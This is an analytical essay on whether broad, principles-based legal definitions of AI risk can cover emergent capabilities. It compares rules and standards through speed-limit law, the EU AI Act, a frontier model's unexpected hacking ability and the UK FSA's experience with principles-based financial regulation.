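# Can principles-based definitions of AI risk keep up with emergent capabilities?

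## What a legal definition of AI risk has to do

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and firms can build it into many products. The same model may answer customers' questions for a bank and write software for an airline. The European Union in 2024 and California in 2025 passed laws that require developers of the most advanced of these models to assess serious risks and deal with them. Any such law has to define the risks it covers. Legislators can write a broad definition, such as every harm a developer could reasonably foresee, or they can list particular dangers, or combine the two. In each case, they have to write the definition before anyone knows what the next model will be able to do.

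A case from 2026 illustrates the difficulty. On 24 February, the US company Anthropic gave its staff an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in testing, the model could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws still unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. The article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* traces the skill to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

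On 7 April Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would get its Mythos model, for defensive work. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that there would be no public release until safeguards existed for the model's most dangerous capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own evaluations and found a step up from earlier models. The institute had been tracking AI hacking abilities since 2023, so the danger was already known. The surprise was how good the model was, and that its skill came from training for something else.

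Anthropic states that its decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety commitments it wrote for itself. The conclusions it reports under that policy cover chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and automated research and development, but not hacking.

Suppose another developer gets the same test results and is less inclined to wait. Its lawyers have to tell management whether the law requires anything, such as more tests, a report to a regulator, or a delay. Their answer will depend on how the law defines the risk.

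### How a model comes to have an ability nobody planned

A language model starts as a very large network of adjustable numbers. The developer's computers run a very large quantity of text through it piece by piece, adjusting the numbers each time so that the network gets slightly better at predicting what comes next. Later rounds of training turn it into a usable assistant, for example by rewarding answers that solve a problem. No engineer writes in the ability to translate Finnish or find a bug. The developer chooses the data, the size of the network and the rewards, then tests the model to find out which abilities it has gained.

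Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Toner and Fist, summarising a series of expert workshops in *Regulating the AI Frontier* (2023), describe the two as strongly correlated for a given type of model, and expect new capabilities to appear first in the models that need the most compute. But a rough guide to a model's general ability is not enough to predict its particular skills.

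An emergent capability is an ability that larger or better-trained models have and that nobody predicted from smaller or earlier ones. Whether an ability counts as emergent therefore depends partly on what observers expected, and the same ability may surprise one observer but not another. Researchers dispute how often emergence really happens and how much apparent emergence is an artifact of how they measure it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so it makes little sense to impose legal duties before training on "models that have capability X" when nobody yet knows which models those are.

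### Rules and principles

*Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) explains the choice between rules and principles with speed limits, an example lawyers have long used. A limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. The legislator has fixed its content in advance, and only the car's speed matters. A law against driving faster than "a reasonable speed" is a principle, which Korobkin, like many legal scholars, calls a "standard". It states a broad aim, and whoever applies it decides what it requires for a particular road, car and time of day.

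Rules can gradually become more like principles, and vice versa. If judges keep excusing drivers who had a good reason to speed, the 70 limit becomes less and less of a rule. In the other direction, Korobkin imagines a law that landlords must provide "habitable" apartments. If one court decides that an apartment without heating isn't habitable, and later courts treat that decision as settling the matter, the principle now contains a rule about heating. Whether leaking roofs or insects make an apartment uninhabitable remains open to argument.

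In the 1990s, Montana used a principle instead of a number for its daytime speed limit. Drivers could go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" in the conditions. In March 1996, a patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour. The road was dry and nearly empty, and Stanko's sports car was almost new, but the road was also narrow, with hills and curves. The officer thought 85 was unreasonable and gave him a ticket, and two juries convicted him.

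The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) reversed the conviction and struck down the speed clause as too vague. The officer had offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. When the judges asked the state's Attorney General, who could not name one either, the answer was that it would always be a matter of judgement. About 190 officers were each applying the statute on the roads without specific guidelines. The statute listed the relevant factors, including traffic, brakes and the width of the road, but gave them no weights.

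The case has limited relevance to AI regulation. Speeding was a criminal offence, and the court applied a doctrine about whether an ordinary person can understand a penal law. An AI developer has lawyers and engineers and can call its regulator, so a vague duty on it might well survive in court. The exchange with the Attorney General is still relevant, because a developer can also ask exactly what would have been enough and get the same answer.

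Montana now uses both a numerical limit and a principle. The Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* (2023) sets a daytime limit of 70 mph on ordinary highways outside towns, and requires drivers to go slower where that is "reasonable and prudent" given the traffic, visibility, weather and road.

### Catching too much and too little

Because legislators write a rule in advance, it will fit some later situations badly. A rule is over-inclusive when it forbids or burdens harmless conduct, and under-inclusive when it permits harmful conduct. Korobkin gives an example of each. A city's ban on noise above 100 decibels at night is under-inclusive because it lets a party host play the stereo at 99 decibels next to an open window six inches from a sleeping neighbour, and it may even encourage hosts to go right up to the limit. A rule requiring manufacturers to fit a certain safety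 device is over-inclusive when it covers those whose product is already so safe that the device does nothing.

In theory, principles avoid being over- or under-inclusive because whoever applies them can consider all the circumstances. But officials and judges make mistakes, and Korobkin notes that a principle can still be over- or under-inclusive as applied, in ways that are harder to spot than a misread number.

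Thresholds in AI law have the same problem as the decibel limit. The EU uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) during training to identify the models that face the strictest rules. Schuett and colleagues observe that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so they treat the threshold as a first filter, to be followed by a proper risk assessment. The threshold can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that some models short of the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for instance because they reach a great many users or because of the software built around them. Cautious legislators will set the threshold low and accept more false alarms, while permissive ones will set it high and accept that it misses more dangerous models.

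### What hangs on the definition

The recurring example here is the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Its central term for these models is "systemic risk", which in the Act means a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has little to do with the banking sense. The term determines which models carry extra duties and, separately, what the developers of those models have to work on.

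According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, developers must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, and report incidents. They must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. These duties apply to systemic risks. If a hazard falls outside the definition of systemic risk, a careful developer may still look for it, but this part of the Act does not oblige anyone to test for it, report it or reduce it.

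The definition also matters after something has gone wrong. Schuett and colleagues distinguish measures that a regulator takes in advance, such as requiring a licence or a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe), from measures that follow a breach, such as fines, liability for damages or removal from the market. No one can punish a breach unless the firm had a duty in the first place. Under a narrow definition, a firm may cause harm without violating any duty, while a very broad one lets the regulator argue in hindsight that the firm should have foreseen the harm.

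The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's general definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A developer can try to estimate both for a known hazard, but it is hard to see what an estimate of probability would be based on for an ability that has not yet appeared.

Three other texts come up repeatedly beside the Act:

- The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to 10 July 2025, is a voluntary document that turns the Act's risk-management duties into concrete steps.
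- California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", a term the statute ties to specified kinds of harm.
- The Consumer Duty of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, in force since July 2023, is not an AI law at all; it requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which makes it a large working example of regulation by principle.

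### Coverage, lead time and certainty

Three tests help in judging any of these definitions. Coverage is whether the definition includes the hazard. Lead time is whether the duty applies before the harm happens. Certainty is whether the firm and the regulator could have agreed beforehand that the definition covered the hazard and that the duty applied.

The Montana laws show that a law can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A 70 mph limit is very certain but has poor coverage, since it permits driving at 65 on sheet ice. The "reasonable and proper" clause covered ice and other winter hazards but failed for lack of certainty. The Montana Supreme Court also mentioned that the state could still use its reckless and careless driving laws to punish motorists who lost control or endangered others. Those laws cover a great deal of bad driving, but if the police can prove carelessness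 only from the wreck, they apply too late to protect the people in the other car.

AI law often has to trade coverage against lead time. A compute threshold gives early and certain notice, because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts. But compute is only an indirect measure of capability, which is itself an indirect measure of the hazard. A duty triggered by a dangerous capability tracks the hazard much more closely, but it cannot begin until somebody has found the capability.

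Lists also take time to update. A listed ban gives firms a fairly clear idea of what they may not do, but only once it is in force. The AI Act's first eight outright bans on uses of AI took effect in February 2025. A ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, needed an amendment and takes effect only in December 2026, 22 months later, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

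The Mythos case also raises the question of how early legal duties should begin. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, calls for model evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and for continuous assessment as well. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for six weeks before the company announced it externally. Before that use began, the company held a 24-hour review for the first time because it was worried about damage to its internal systems. A duty that starts with the sale of a model would not have covered those six weeks, and how far the call for continuous assessment covers them depends on the reader's interpretation.

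Certainty is the easiest of the three to misjudge, because people mostly judge it in hindsight. Since April 2026, hardly anyone would dispute that a model trained to write code may turn out to be good at breaking into computers. A definition provided certainty only if a developer's lawyer and an official would both have said the same in January and agreed on how much testing was needed.

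## Deciding how specific the definition should be

A legislator who wants the developer's lawyer and the official to agree in advance can write a more detailed definition, but somebody has to find out what belongs in it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between a rule and a principle largely as a question of when to do that work. For a rule, legislators study the problem before anyone acts. A principle takes less work to write, but every firm that has to follow it and every official or judge who has to apply it must then work out what it requires.

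The more often a rule will be used, therefore, the stronger the case for writing one. Everyone who follows a rule benefits from the same research, whereas people applying a principle repeat much of that research each time. If thousands of similar cases come up every year, writing a rule soon saves more work than it takes. A principle is better when hardly any two cases are alike, because a legislator who tries to settle them all in advance will do a lot of work on situations that never arise.

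Kaplow also expects people to conform more closely to a law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A firm that needs months of legal advice to interpret a principle may just guess.

Kaplow treats the timing of the decision and the amount of detail as separate problems, including in a later survey, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997). People who complain that rules are crude often compare a very short rule with a judge who considers everything. A longer rule could have included most of what the judge considers.

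That reply works only if legislators could have got the information in advance with enough effort. For an ability that no model has yet shown, they mostly can't. Even with unlimited study, a legislator in 2023 probably couldn't have predicted how well a 2026 model would find zero-day vulnerabilities, while an official applying a principle in 2026 can look at the test results. This is probably the best theoretical argument for principles in AI law. But a definition limited to foreseeable harm loses part of this advantage, because the official then has to judge by what the firm could have known beforehand.

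### An invented example

Suppose a regulator has to choose between a list of named risks and a principle, either of which would last one year. In this invented example, the list costs €10 million to write and €0.1 million per model to apply. The principle costs €2 million to write and €0.6 million per model to apply, because each developer has to work out what it means for its own model.

| | 12 models a year | 30 models a year |
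|---|---|---|
| List | 11.2 | 13 |
| Principle | 9.2 | 20 |

The list and the principle cost the same if the text covers 16 models over its life. If there are 12 models a year and the list stays usable for two years, it covers 24 models and costs 12.4, against 16.4 for the principle. Fast technical change favours the principle here because it shortens the life of a list.

So far the example leaves out hazards that are not on the list. Suppose the list misses all of them, and each hazard the law misses costs 5. At 30 models, the principle costs 7 more to run than the list. If it catches every unlisted hazard, it costs less overall once there are more than 1.4 such hazards a year (7 divided by 5). If it catches only 60% of them, it saves an average of 3 per hazard, and the break-even point rises to 2.3 a year. At 20%, the break-even point is seven a year, and a principle that catches none never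 makes up its extra cost.

A cost of 5 is modest for a serious accident, since it is only half the price of drafting the list. With a cost of 500, a principle that catches 60% pays for itself if one unlisted hazard turns up every 43 years. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 70% is then worth 50 per hazard, more than it costs to write and run either law for the year. For severe hazards, the choice between the laws soon depends on the catch rate rather than on drafting costs and legal fees. Legislators can also do more about the catch rate than about the other figures, since they have little control over how often new hazards appear.

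Legislators can also combine a list with a principle. At 30 models, the combination costs at most 33, which is 20 more than the list alone. Even if the principle caught every unlisted hazard, there would have to be four a year, each costing 5, to justify the extra 20. The actual added cost should be lower, because a developer that has worked through the list has already done part of the general assessment.

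The example leaves out false alarms, and a broad principle is likely to produce more of them. It also counts a hazard as caught once the duty applies, although the developer may still fail to find or fix it.

### Three ways to ground a pilot

The catch rate of a principle depends on how people read its words. Diver's 1983 law review article, *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, names three qualities a drafter should want. A text is transparent if its words have a clear meaning that readers share, accessible if readers can apply it to a real case without much trouble, and congruent if applying it produces the results the policymaker wanted.

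Diver's illustration is the retirement of airline pilots. The aim is that pilots should stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Diver compares three ways of writing this down:

- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after their sixtieth birthday, which was the actual US rule at the time.
- Nobody may fly one who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident".
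- Nobody may fly one whose combination of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements appears in a set of tables.

The birthday rule is easy to read and apply, but it grounds healthy pilots and may let some dangerous ones keep flying. The second version is short and seems close to the aim, but readers will disagree about what is unreasonable. The tables may separate safe pilots from unsafe ones quite well, but every case takes a lot of work.

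Fixing one problem in a definition tends to create a similar one elsewhere. If the drafter exempts fit sixty-year-old pilots, the drafter then has to define fitness. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while Diver's alternative of pressing 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes is exact but has little to do with flying. Adding factors such as age and alertness to the "unreasonable risk" version helps little unless the drafter also weights them. The Montana Supreme Court faulted the state's speed law for the same omission.

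A compute threshold in AI law is like a rule that pilots must retire at a certain birthday. A large grid of test scores would be like a rule that judges pilots by tables of medical results. The grid would work less well for AI, because doctors know that a pilot's eyesight matters, but nobody can include the right test for an ability that nobody has thought of.

Diver also describes how to measure the three qualities. A researcher would give a sample of the intended readers hypothetical cases and ask them to apply the text. Agreement among the readers measures transparency, agreement with the drafter's intended answers measures congruence, and the time they take measures accessibility. Diver considers these measures expensive proxies at best, but they might still be worth the money for an AI definition. The European Commission could give twenty lawyers and twenty officials the same account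 of a model's test results, then ask each of them whether the duty applies. That would test certainty fairly directly, but it would be a poorer test of coverage, because whoever writes the cases can include only hazards they have thought of.

Diver warns that a more exact text may only replace one kind of error with another. If a drafter leaves a hazard off a list, Diver calls the error misspecification. A developer that wrongly decides a hazard falls outside a principle makes an error of misapplication. In the invented example, the drafter causes all of the list's misses, while many of the principle's misses would come from the firms interpreting it.

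Drafters may also choose open wording for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Diver expects large bodies with divided opinions to prefer it because it leaves them less to agree on, especially if a smaller group will fill in the content later. The European Parliament and 27 national governments fit that description. A broad phrase in an AI law may reflect a considered view about uncertainty, or it may just be the wording everyone could agree on.

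### Who fills in the detail

Schuett and colleagues apply this older debate to frontier AI. They argue that specificity should be judged for each requirement rather than for a whole law, because each requirement has its own place on a spectrum between principle and rule. For example, the most abstract version of a duty to test a model requires developers to use "adequate methods" to test its properties. A middle version names the types of capability they must test for, and the most specific version prescribes the tests.

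For now, Schuett and colleagues would keep the definition largely abstract. A model's abilities may show up only after testers give it tools, better instructions or further training, and Schuett and colleagues think its developer is best placed to know which of these will work.

Their two comparison tables set a pure rule against a pure principle. They cover a good deal of ground, and these are the points that bear most on a definition of risk:

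| | Rule | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Who settles the content, and when | Policymakers, when drafting | Firms, when acting; the regulator checks afterwards |
| What the drafter must know | Which behaviour is adequate | The aim |
| Fit | Often over- or under-inclusive | Usually neither |
| Updating | More frequent, and sometimes difficult | Less frequent |
| Responsibility | Policymakers answer for whether the rule serves its aim | Shifts partly to firms, which can leave gaps |
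| Typical bad response | Box-ticking and use of loopholes | Too much or too little compliance, depending on the firm's attitude to risk |
| Enforcement | Easier to check and often cheaper | Harder to check and often more expensive |

Mixtures are much more common in practice, as Schuett and colleagues point out, but the first row still matters because of who interprets the rule. In the Montana case, a police officer and then the courts decided what "reasonable" meant. With AI, the developer first decides what it means for its own product, and the regulator gets involved later.

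To place a requirement on the spectrum, they ask how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows which behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely the firms' interests match the public's. The answers set an upper limit on how specific the requirement should be.

A legislature, a regulator, or a body that writes voluntary technical standards could supply the detail. Whoever does so should have the expertise and the right incentives, be able to revise the text quickly, and be subject to supervision by a higher authority. Legislatures usually take the longest to make changes, but standards bodies can also be slow if many parties have to agree.

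Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices from a British government paper, including model testing, security and the reporting of information. The definition of risk is not one of the nine, so applying their method to it goes beyond their paper. The first question is still useful here. People understand some AI hazards much better than others, which suggests that a single definition could be specific about the hazards that are well understood and leave the rest to a principle.

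They recommend that legislators begin with broad duties, such as reducing risks from frontier systems to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties should closely watch how developers carry out these duties, and some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Governments should urgently build the expertise this requires. As good practice emerges, more of the requirements should become rules. Without close oversight, a broad duty leaves each developer to decide what it owes the public.

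### Does a foreseeability clause stay up to date by itself?

The two entries in the comparison that matter most for emergent capabilities are that principles are usually not under-inclusive and that they need less updating. Both are plausible for the principles that Schuett and colleagues use as examples, such as a duty to make frontier systems "safe and secure", because a hazard makes a system unsafe whether or not anyone expected it.

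Legislators often hesitate to go that far, because a firm would then be in breach over something it could not have known about. They usually soften the duty with a foreseeability test, which makes a firm answerable only for harms that a reasonable firm in its position would have expected. This test completely changes the first entry. If the aim is to protect people from serious harm, a definition limited to foreseeable harm is under-inclusive by design, because it leaves out hazards that no reasonable firm would have expected. In the invented example, the definition would catch none of those hazards, so the 60% would have to come from hazards that the drafters left off the list but a careful developer could have expected.

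Lists may omit many foreseeable hazards. Hacking by AI models, for example, was a known danger well before Mythos, but a list could have left it out. A foreseeability test can therefore catch a good deal that a list misses. How much depends on how many of the omitted hazards are true surprises, and nobody has a good figure for that.

The second entry is less likely to become outdated. Once an unexpected hazard has appeared in one model and become public, a reasonable developer of the next model would expect it, so the principle covers it without amendment. The ninth ban in the EU AI Act, by contrast, required an amendment. Diver points out that society bears the losses while a faulty rule awaits amendment. A foreseeability clause can avoid much of that delay.

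A definition that covers foreseeable hazards doesn't cover a new hazard for the first developer to encounter it, and covers it for later developers only if the news spreads. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in testing and doesn't disclose it leaves its competitors free to call the hazard unforeseeable. The legislature or regulator updates a list once for everyone, whereas each firm's risk staff must update their reading of a principle separately and at different speeds, so two firms may disagree for months about whether a hazard has become foreseeable. Because the principle's wording stays the same, an outsider may not notice that what it requires in practice has changed.

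### The seven assumptions in late 2026

Schuett and colleagues base their recommendation on seven assumptions. They say a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if any of them is in doubt.

They assume that the risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly. This still holds, as the Mythos case shows. They also assume that many safety practices are new, which is now only partly true. In 2024 they could write that best practices for testing dangerous capabilities did not exist, but developers in the EU now have the Code of Practice. Writing steps down doesn't prove that they work, but it gives regulators something to base rules on.

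Another assumption, that developers are best placed to invent safety measures, remains broadly right, since they employ many of the leading researchers and can give them unrestricted access to the models. But outsiders can also do useful testing, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it ran its own evaluations of Mythos.

The assumption that developers' interests differ from the public's is harder to judge from the Mythos case. Anthropic chose to hold its model back, but one firm's restraint is weak evidence of how others will act, and the underlying worry was that competition pushes developers to spend too little on safety. That worry is a good reason for oversight, but as Schuett and colleagues admit, it does not settle the choice between rules and principles, because a firm with the wrong incentives may read a principle in its own favour or look for loopholes in a rule.

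They also assume that developers can live with legal uncertainty because they are a handful of companies with millions of customers and valuations in the billions. The biggest can afford the lawyers, but two rich firms can still read the same principle differently, and the one with the narrower reading spends less time on testing. The assumption also weakens if cheaper computing lets smaller developers cross a fixed compute threshold.

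The last two assumptions are that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that they are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Governments have added some expertise, as the Security Institute's work shows, but a testing body's expertise is of limited use to a regulator that cannot draw on it.

This looks like the weakest of the seven for unexpected hazards. A developer's risk assessment can be thorough about every hazard it covers and still omit the important one. Although checking a document is usually easier than writing one, an official can notice this gap only by thinking of the missing hazard, as the author of a list would have to. Officials do have one advantage over any single developer, because they can read every developer's assessment and may find in one a hazard that another left out.

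On balance, the assumptions about the risks have held up well since 2024, but those about practices and regulators have held up less well. That supports keeping a principle for unfamiliar hazards. It also suggests that the move towards rules for familiar ones could already be under way.

### The case for starting with rules

Regulators can also start with detailed rules and move towards principles later. Schuett and colleagues give the example of US nuclear regulation, where in-house experts first wrote detailed requirements. The regulator began moving towards principles in the 1990s, when it had become clear that the requirements seemed too burdensome yet had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. The precedent is imperfect because nuclear technology came out of the military and the early regulators knew more than the industry, whereas AI regulators started out knowing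 less.

They think starting with rules would make sense if adequate safety measures existed and policymakers could write them down, if others, such as universities, could develop safety measures comparably well, and if legal certainty were a main objective. Such rules might specify permitted training procedures, forbid particular capabilities or cap the compute developers may use. In 2024 they did not think these conditions held overall.

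Diver's analysis favours precise rules where offences are easy to conceal, as with unsafe transport of chemicals or overfishing. A developer's failure to look for a hazard is also easy to conceal, because it leaves very little trace. If the law requires a named test and a record of the result, an inspector can ask for the record. If the law requires only reasonable care, the inspector has to show that a reasonable firm would have run the test.

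A similar problem arises with cost, because the developer knows what another month of testing would cost and the official generally doesn't. If the duty is to do what is reasonable, the developer can overstate the cost and argue that the extra month would be excessive. A fixed requirement removes that argument, though it may also force the developer to spend an unnecessary month testing a harmless model.

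Administrative lawyers have often favoured precision too. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, generally supported precise rules. It urged the Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, to put certain policies into rules "to the maximum feasible extent". Courts have required precision in some cases and flexibility in others. Diver cites a state judge who barred a liquor board from refusing licences until it had written rules to explain "public interest", and a federal court that made the Federal Communications Commission consider requests for exceptions to rules it had applied too rigidly.

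Legislators can already specify which categories of information developers must report, as Schuett and colleagues accept. They could probably also specify record-keeping requirements and tests for well-known hazards. But these rules would not cover a hazard missing from the list, and the invented example shows how serious that gap can become.

But a rule could require testing without naming the hazard. It could, say, require 500 hours of open-ended testing by outside experts before anyone, including the developer's own staff, uses the model. The hours are easy to count, so the rule would score well on certainty, and the duty would apply before release. The testing might also reveal an ability that nobody had listed or foreseen. However, a developer could hire undemanding testers and simply let them fill the 500 hours, so an official would still have to judge whether the search was serious.

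## What happened to principles and rules in financial regulation

Financial regulators have long supervised firms that know far more about their own business than any official does. They use broad principles for some requirements and exact numbers for others. Both approaches failed in places during the banking crisis of 2007 to 2009.

The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks, insurers and brokers until 2013, ran the best-known experiment with principles-based regulation. Its rulebook began with eleven Principles for Businesses. Principle 6, for example, required firms to treat their customers fairly.

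The principles came partly out of a dispute over who had authority over the rules. Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, traces their history in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008). In the late 1980s, industry bodies wrote many of the rules for their own members, and the law did not make clear whether they or the FSA's predecessor had the final say. The predecessor could approve an industry body but couldn't then order it to change its rules. In 1992 it issued ten principles that applied to every firm, mainly to settle who was in charge.

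In April 2007, the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) published its case for "more principles-based regulation". It argued that detailed rules had failed to stop firms selling people unsuitable financial products, and encouraged firms to follow the letter of a rule and forget its purpose. It also argued that senior managers and small firms would find principles easier to understand. The FSA expected principles to last longer than detailed rules in a fast-changing market, as legislators now hope broad definitions of AI risk will. Politicians had a further motive, since London was competing with New York for financial business and a lighter rulebook was a selling point.

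The rulebook didn't become much lighter. The FSA cut its money-laundering rules to two pages, but the old rules had mostly repeated legislation and industry guidance. The Handbook still ran to several thousand pages, and EU law limited how much more the FSA could remove.

### A trade that nobody had thought to ban

The FSA had an early chance to show how it could use a principle when five traders in Citigroup's London office built a program that placed sell orders for European government bonds on many markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds and bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The orders were for more bonds than existed, and they disrupted several markets for days.

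In June 2005, the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and took away its £9.96 million profit from a set of trades. Black reports that the trades broke no specific rule, because neither the rule-makers nor anyone else in the market had imagined them. The FSA relied only on two principles, which required firms to conduct their business with due care and to organise their affairs responsibly with adequate risk management.

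This is the best evidence in the British record that a principle can cover something nobody foresaw. But the FSA acted only after several days of market disruption, so the principle had good coverage but poor lead time. The FSA also had to show that the firm was at fault in some way. Citigroup's traders had planned their strategy, so fault was easier to establish than it would be for an AI developer whose model turned out to have an ability nobody had looked for.

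The FSA's first leaders promised firms that it would not punish them for breaching a principle alone, but it later did. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) reports that 30% of enforcement actions relied only on principles in 2006/07 and 44% did a year later.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a British mortgage bank that borrowed much of its money from other financial institutions instead of from savers. This wholesale funding became scarce in August 2007, and in September the Bank of England had to act as its lender of last resort. Between Friday 14 and Monday 17 September, savers queued to withdraw their money in the first run on a British bank since Victorian times. The run stopped after the government guaranteed the deposits, and the government nationalised the bank in early 2008.

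The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*, published in January 2008, blamed Northern Rock's difficulties mainly on its directors and their reckless business model. It also concluded that the Financial Services Authority had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty".

An FSA risk panel decided eighteen months before the run that Northern Rock deserved the lightest level of supervision, and extended the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). Supervisors were supposed to keep a "close and continuous" watch on the bank between those reviews, but Black describes their supervision as remote and ad hoc. The rest of the FSA assumed they were monitoring the bank much more.

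The FSA's own auditors then examined its supervision of the bank from January 2005 to August 2007. The Independent listed their four main criticisms:

- The supervisors did not press the bank's managers hard enough about how changing markets could hurt its business model.
- Their own managers did not check the quality of their work properly.
- Too few people were supervising the bank.
- The FSA did not make full use of the information about risk that it already had.

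None of these criticisms is about the wording of a principle, and the hazard was not new. *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*, a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, records that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA had found in 2004 that there were gaps in their ability to handle a failing bank, but had not made closing them a priority.

Principle 3, the risk management principle that the FSA had used against Citigroup, was broad enough to cover a bank that could not survive a pause in its funding. It did no good because nobody applied it to Northern Rock in time. Black's explanation is that the FSA decided which firms needed attention using a separate scoring system, which different people had built and which did not draw on the Principles. Staff used the Principles only when considering whether to punish a firm.

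An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. Its legislation might define risk broadly, but it might assign inspectors according to a short list of familiar hazards. The broad definition would then help it bring a case after an accident but do little to prevent one.

It is also unclear what better supervision would have achieved. Langton (2008), in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*, quotes the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, as calling this "impossible to judge". Sants had an obvious interest in saying so, but even an attentive supervisor might have failed to persuade a profitable bank to abandon its business model in 2006.

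### What the regulator changed

In October 2008, the Chancellor asked Adair Turner, the FSA's new chairman, to review the causes of the wider crisis. *The Turner Review* (FSA, 2009) recommended that supervisors focus on banks' business models, strategies and risks. Until then, they had mainly checked whether a bank had the right systems and procedures. The review also proposed blunt numerical limits, including a cap on a bank's total assets relative to its capital, however safe those assets looked.

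Turner told members of parliament more about what had gone wrong. He said regulators in many countries had believed that markets correct themselves, and that managers could be left to make sensible decisions as long as the procedures were in place. Meanwhile, he said, British politicians of both main parties had been pressing the FSA to be less intrusive.

The FSA then dropped the label "principles-based" and called itself "outcomes-focused", but kept all eleven principles. The real changes were in supervision. Sants explained the new attitude by saying that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Black reports that the FSA increased its supervisory staff by 30% and started interviewing candidates for the most influential jobs in financial firms. By January 2010 it had held 332 interviews and rejected 25 applicants. Previously, it had mostly checked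 such candidates for criminal convictions, including for driving offences.

### Principles on paper and in practice

The British story is confusing partly because people used "principles-based" to mean several different things, which Black separates. Regulation is formally principles-based if the rulebook contains broad statements of purpose that take priority over the details. It is substantively principles-based if the regulator does things like discuss with firms what a requirement means, interpret it by its purpose, judge firms by results and negotiate before punishing them.

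Principles-based law and principles-based practice can exist without each other. British Columbia's legislature passed a principles-based securities law in 2004 that never came into force, but the province's regulator adopted much of the new approach under the old detailed law. US accounting rules contained broad principles that people often applied like a checklist.

Black calls principles-based regulation "full" when the rulebook and the regulator's behaviour match. In a "polycentric" version, outsiders help work out what the principles mean. On the London Stock Exchange's junior market, for example, each company must keep an approved adviser, who tells it what "appropriate" corporate governance involves. Outsiders also helped write the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which makes the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI polycentric in a similar way.

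The FSA applied the same Principles very differently in two areas. For firms selling to the public, it ran Treating Customers Fairly, a programme that rested almost entirely on Principle 6. Firms had to show that they treated customers fairly at every stage, from designing a product to handling complaints, and had to send "mystery shoppers" to test their own sales staff. Some firms offered surveys showing that their customers were satisfied, but the FSA refused to accept these as proof because people often can't tell that a financial product is unsuitable for them. The Consumer Duty, introduced by the FSA's successor, takes a similar approach and requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm.

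The FSA gave the large banks' wholesale business nothing like this treatment. Black suggests that politics explains much of the difference, since retail customers are voters and wholesale business can easily move abroad. Black also argues that the FSA's problem may have been that it was not principles-based enough. That is plausible, but the retail programme is weak evidence for it, because in 2008 Black could not yet say whether the programme had reduced mis-selling.

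Lawrence Cunningham, an American law professor, argued in the 2007 article *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems"* that it is misleading to call a whole system "rules-based" or "principles-based", because real systems of corporate, securities and accounting law always mix rules with principles.

The aftermath of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, supports this. British accounting regulators escaped much of the criticism by presenting their approach as principles-based, but the legal scholar David Kershaw found that the relevant British and American provisions were almost identical.

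Black accepts that the presence of principles is a poor guide to how a regulator will behave, and responds by distinguishing form from substance. This seems right, and it affects how to interpret the crisis. Britain had principles, but it also had numerical capital requirements for its banks under international agreements. Anyone who blames principles for the failure of British banks has to explain why those requirements didn't prevent it.

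### How principles drift into rules

Black also describes seven paradoxes, which are ways that principles can produce the opposite of what their supporters want. The paradoxes about interpretation, compliance and enforcement are the most relevant to AI.

People who apply general principles often settle on a specific requirement. The junior market's rules set no minimum for the proportion of shares a company had to offer to the public, but in practice the Exchange expected at least 10%. Regular advisers knew this, so it caused them little trouble, but a newcomer could not have learned it from the rulebook.

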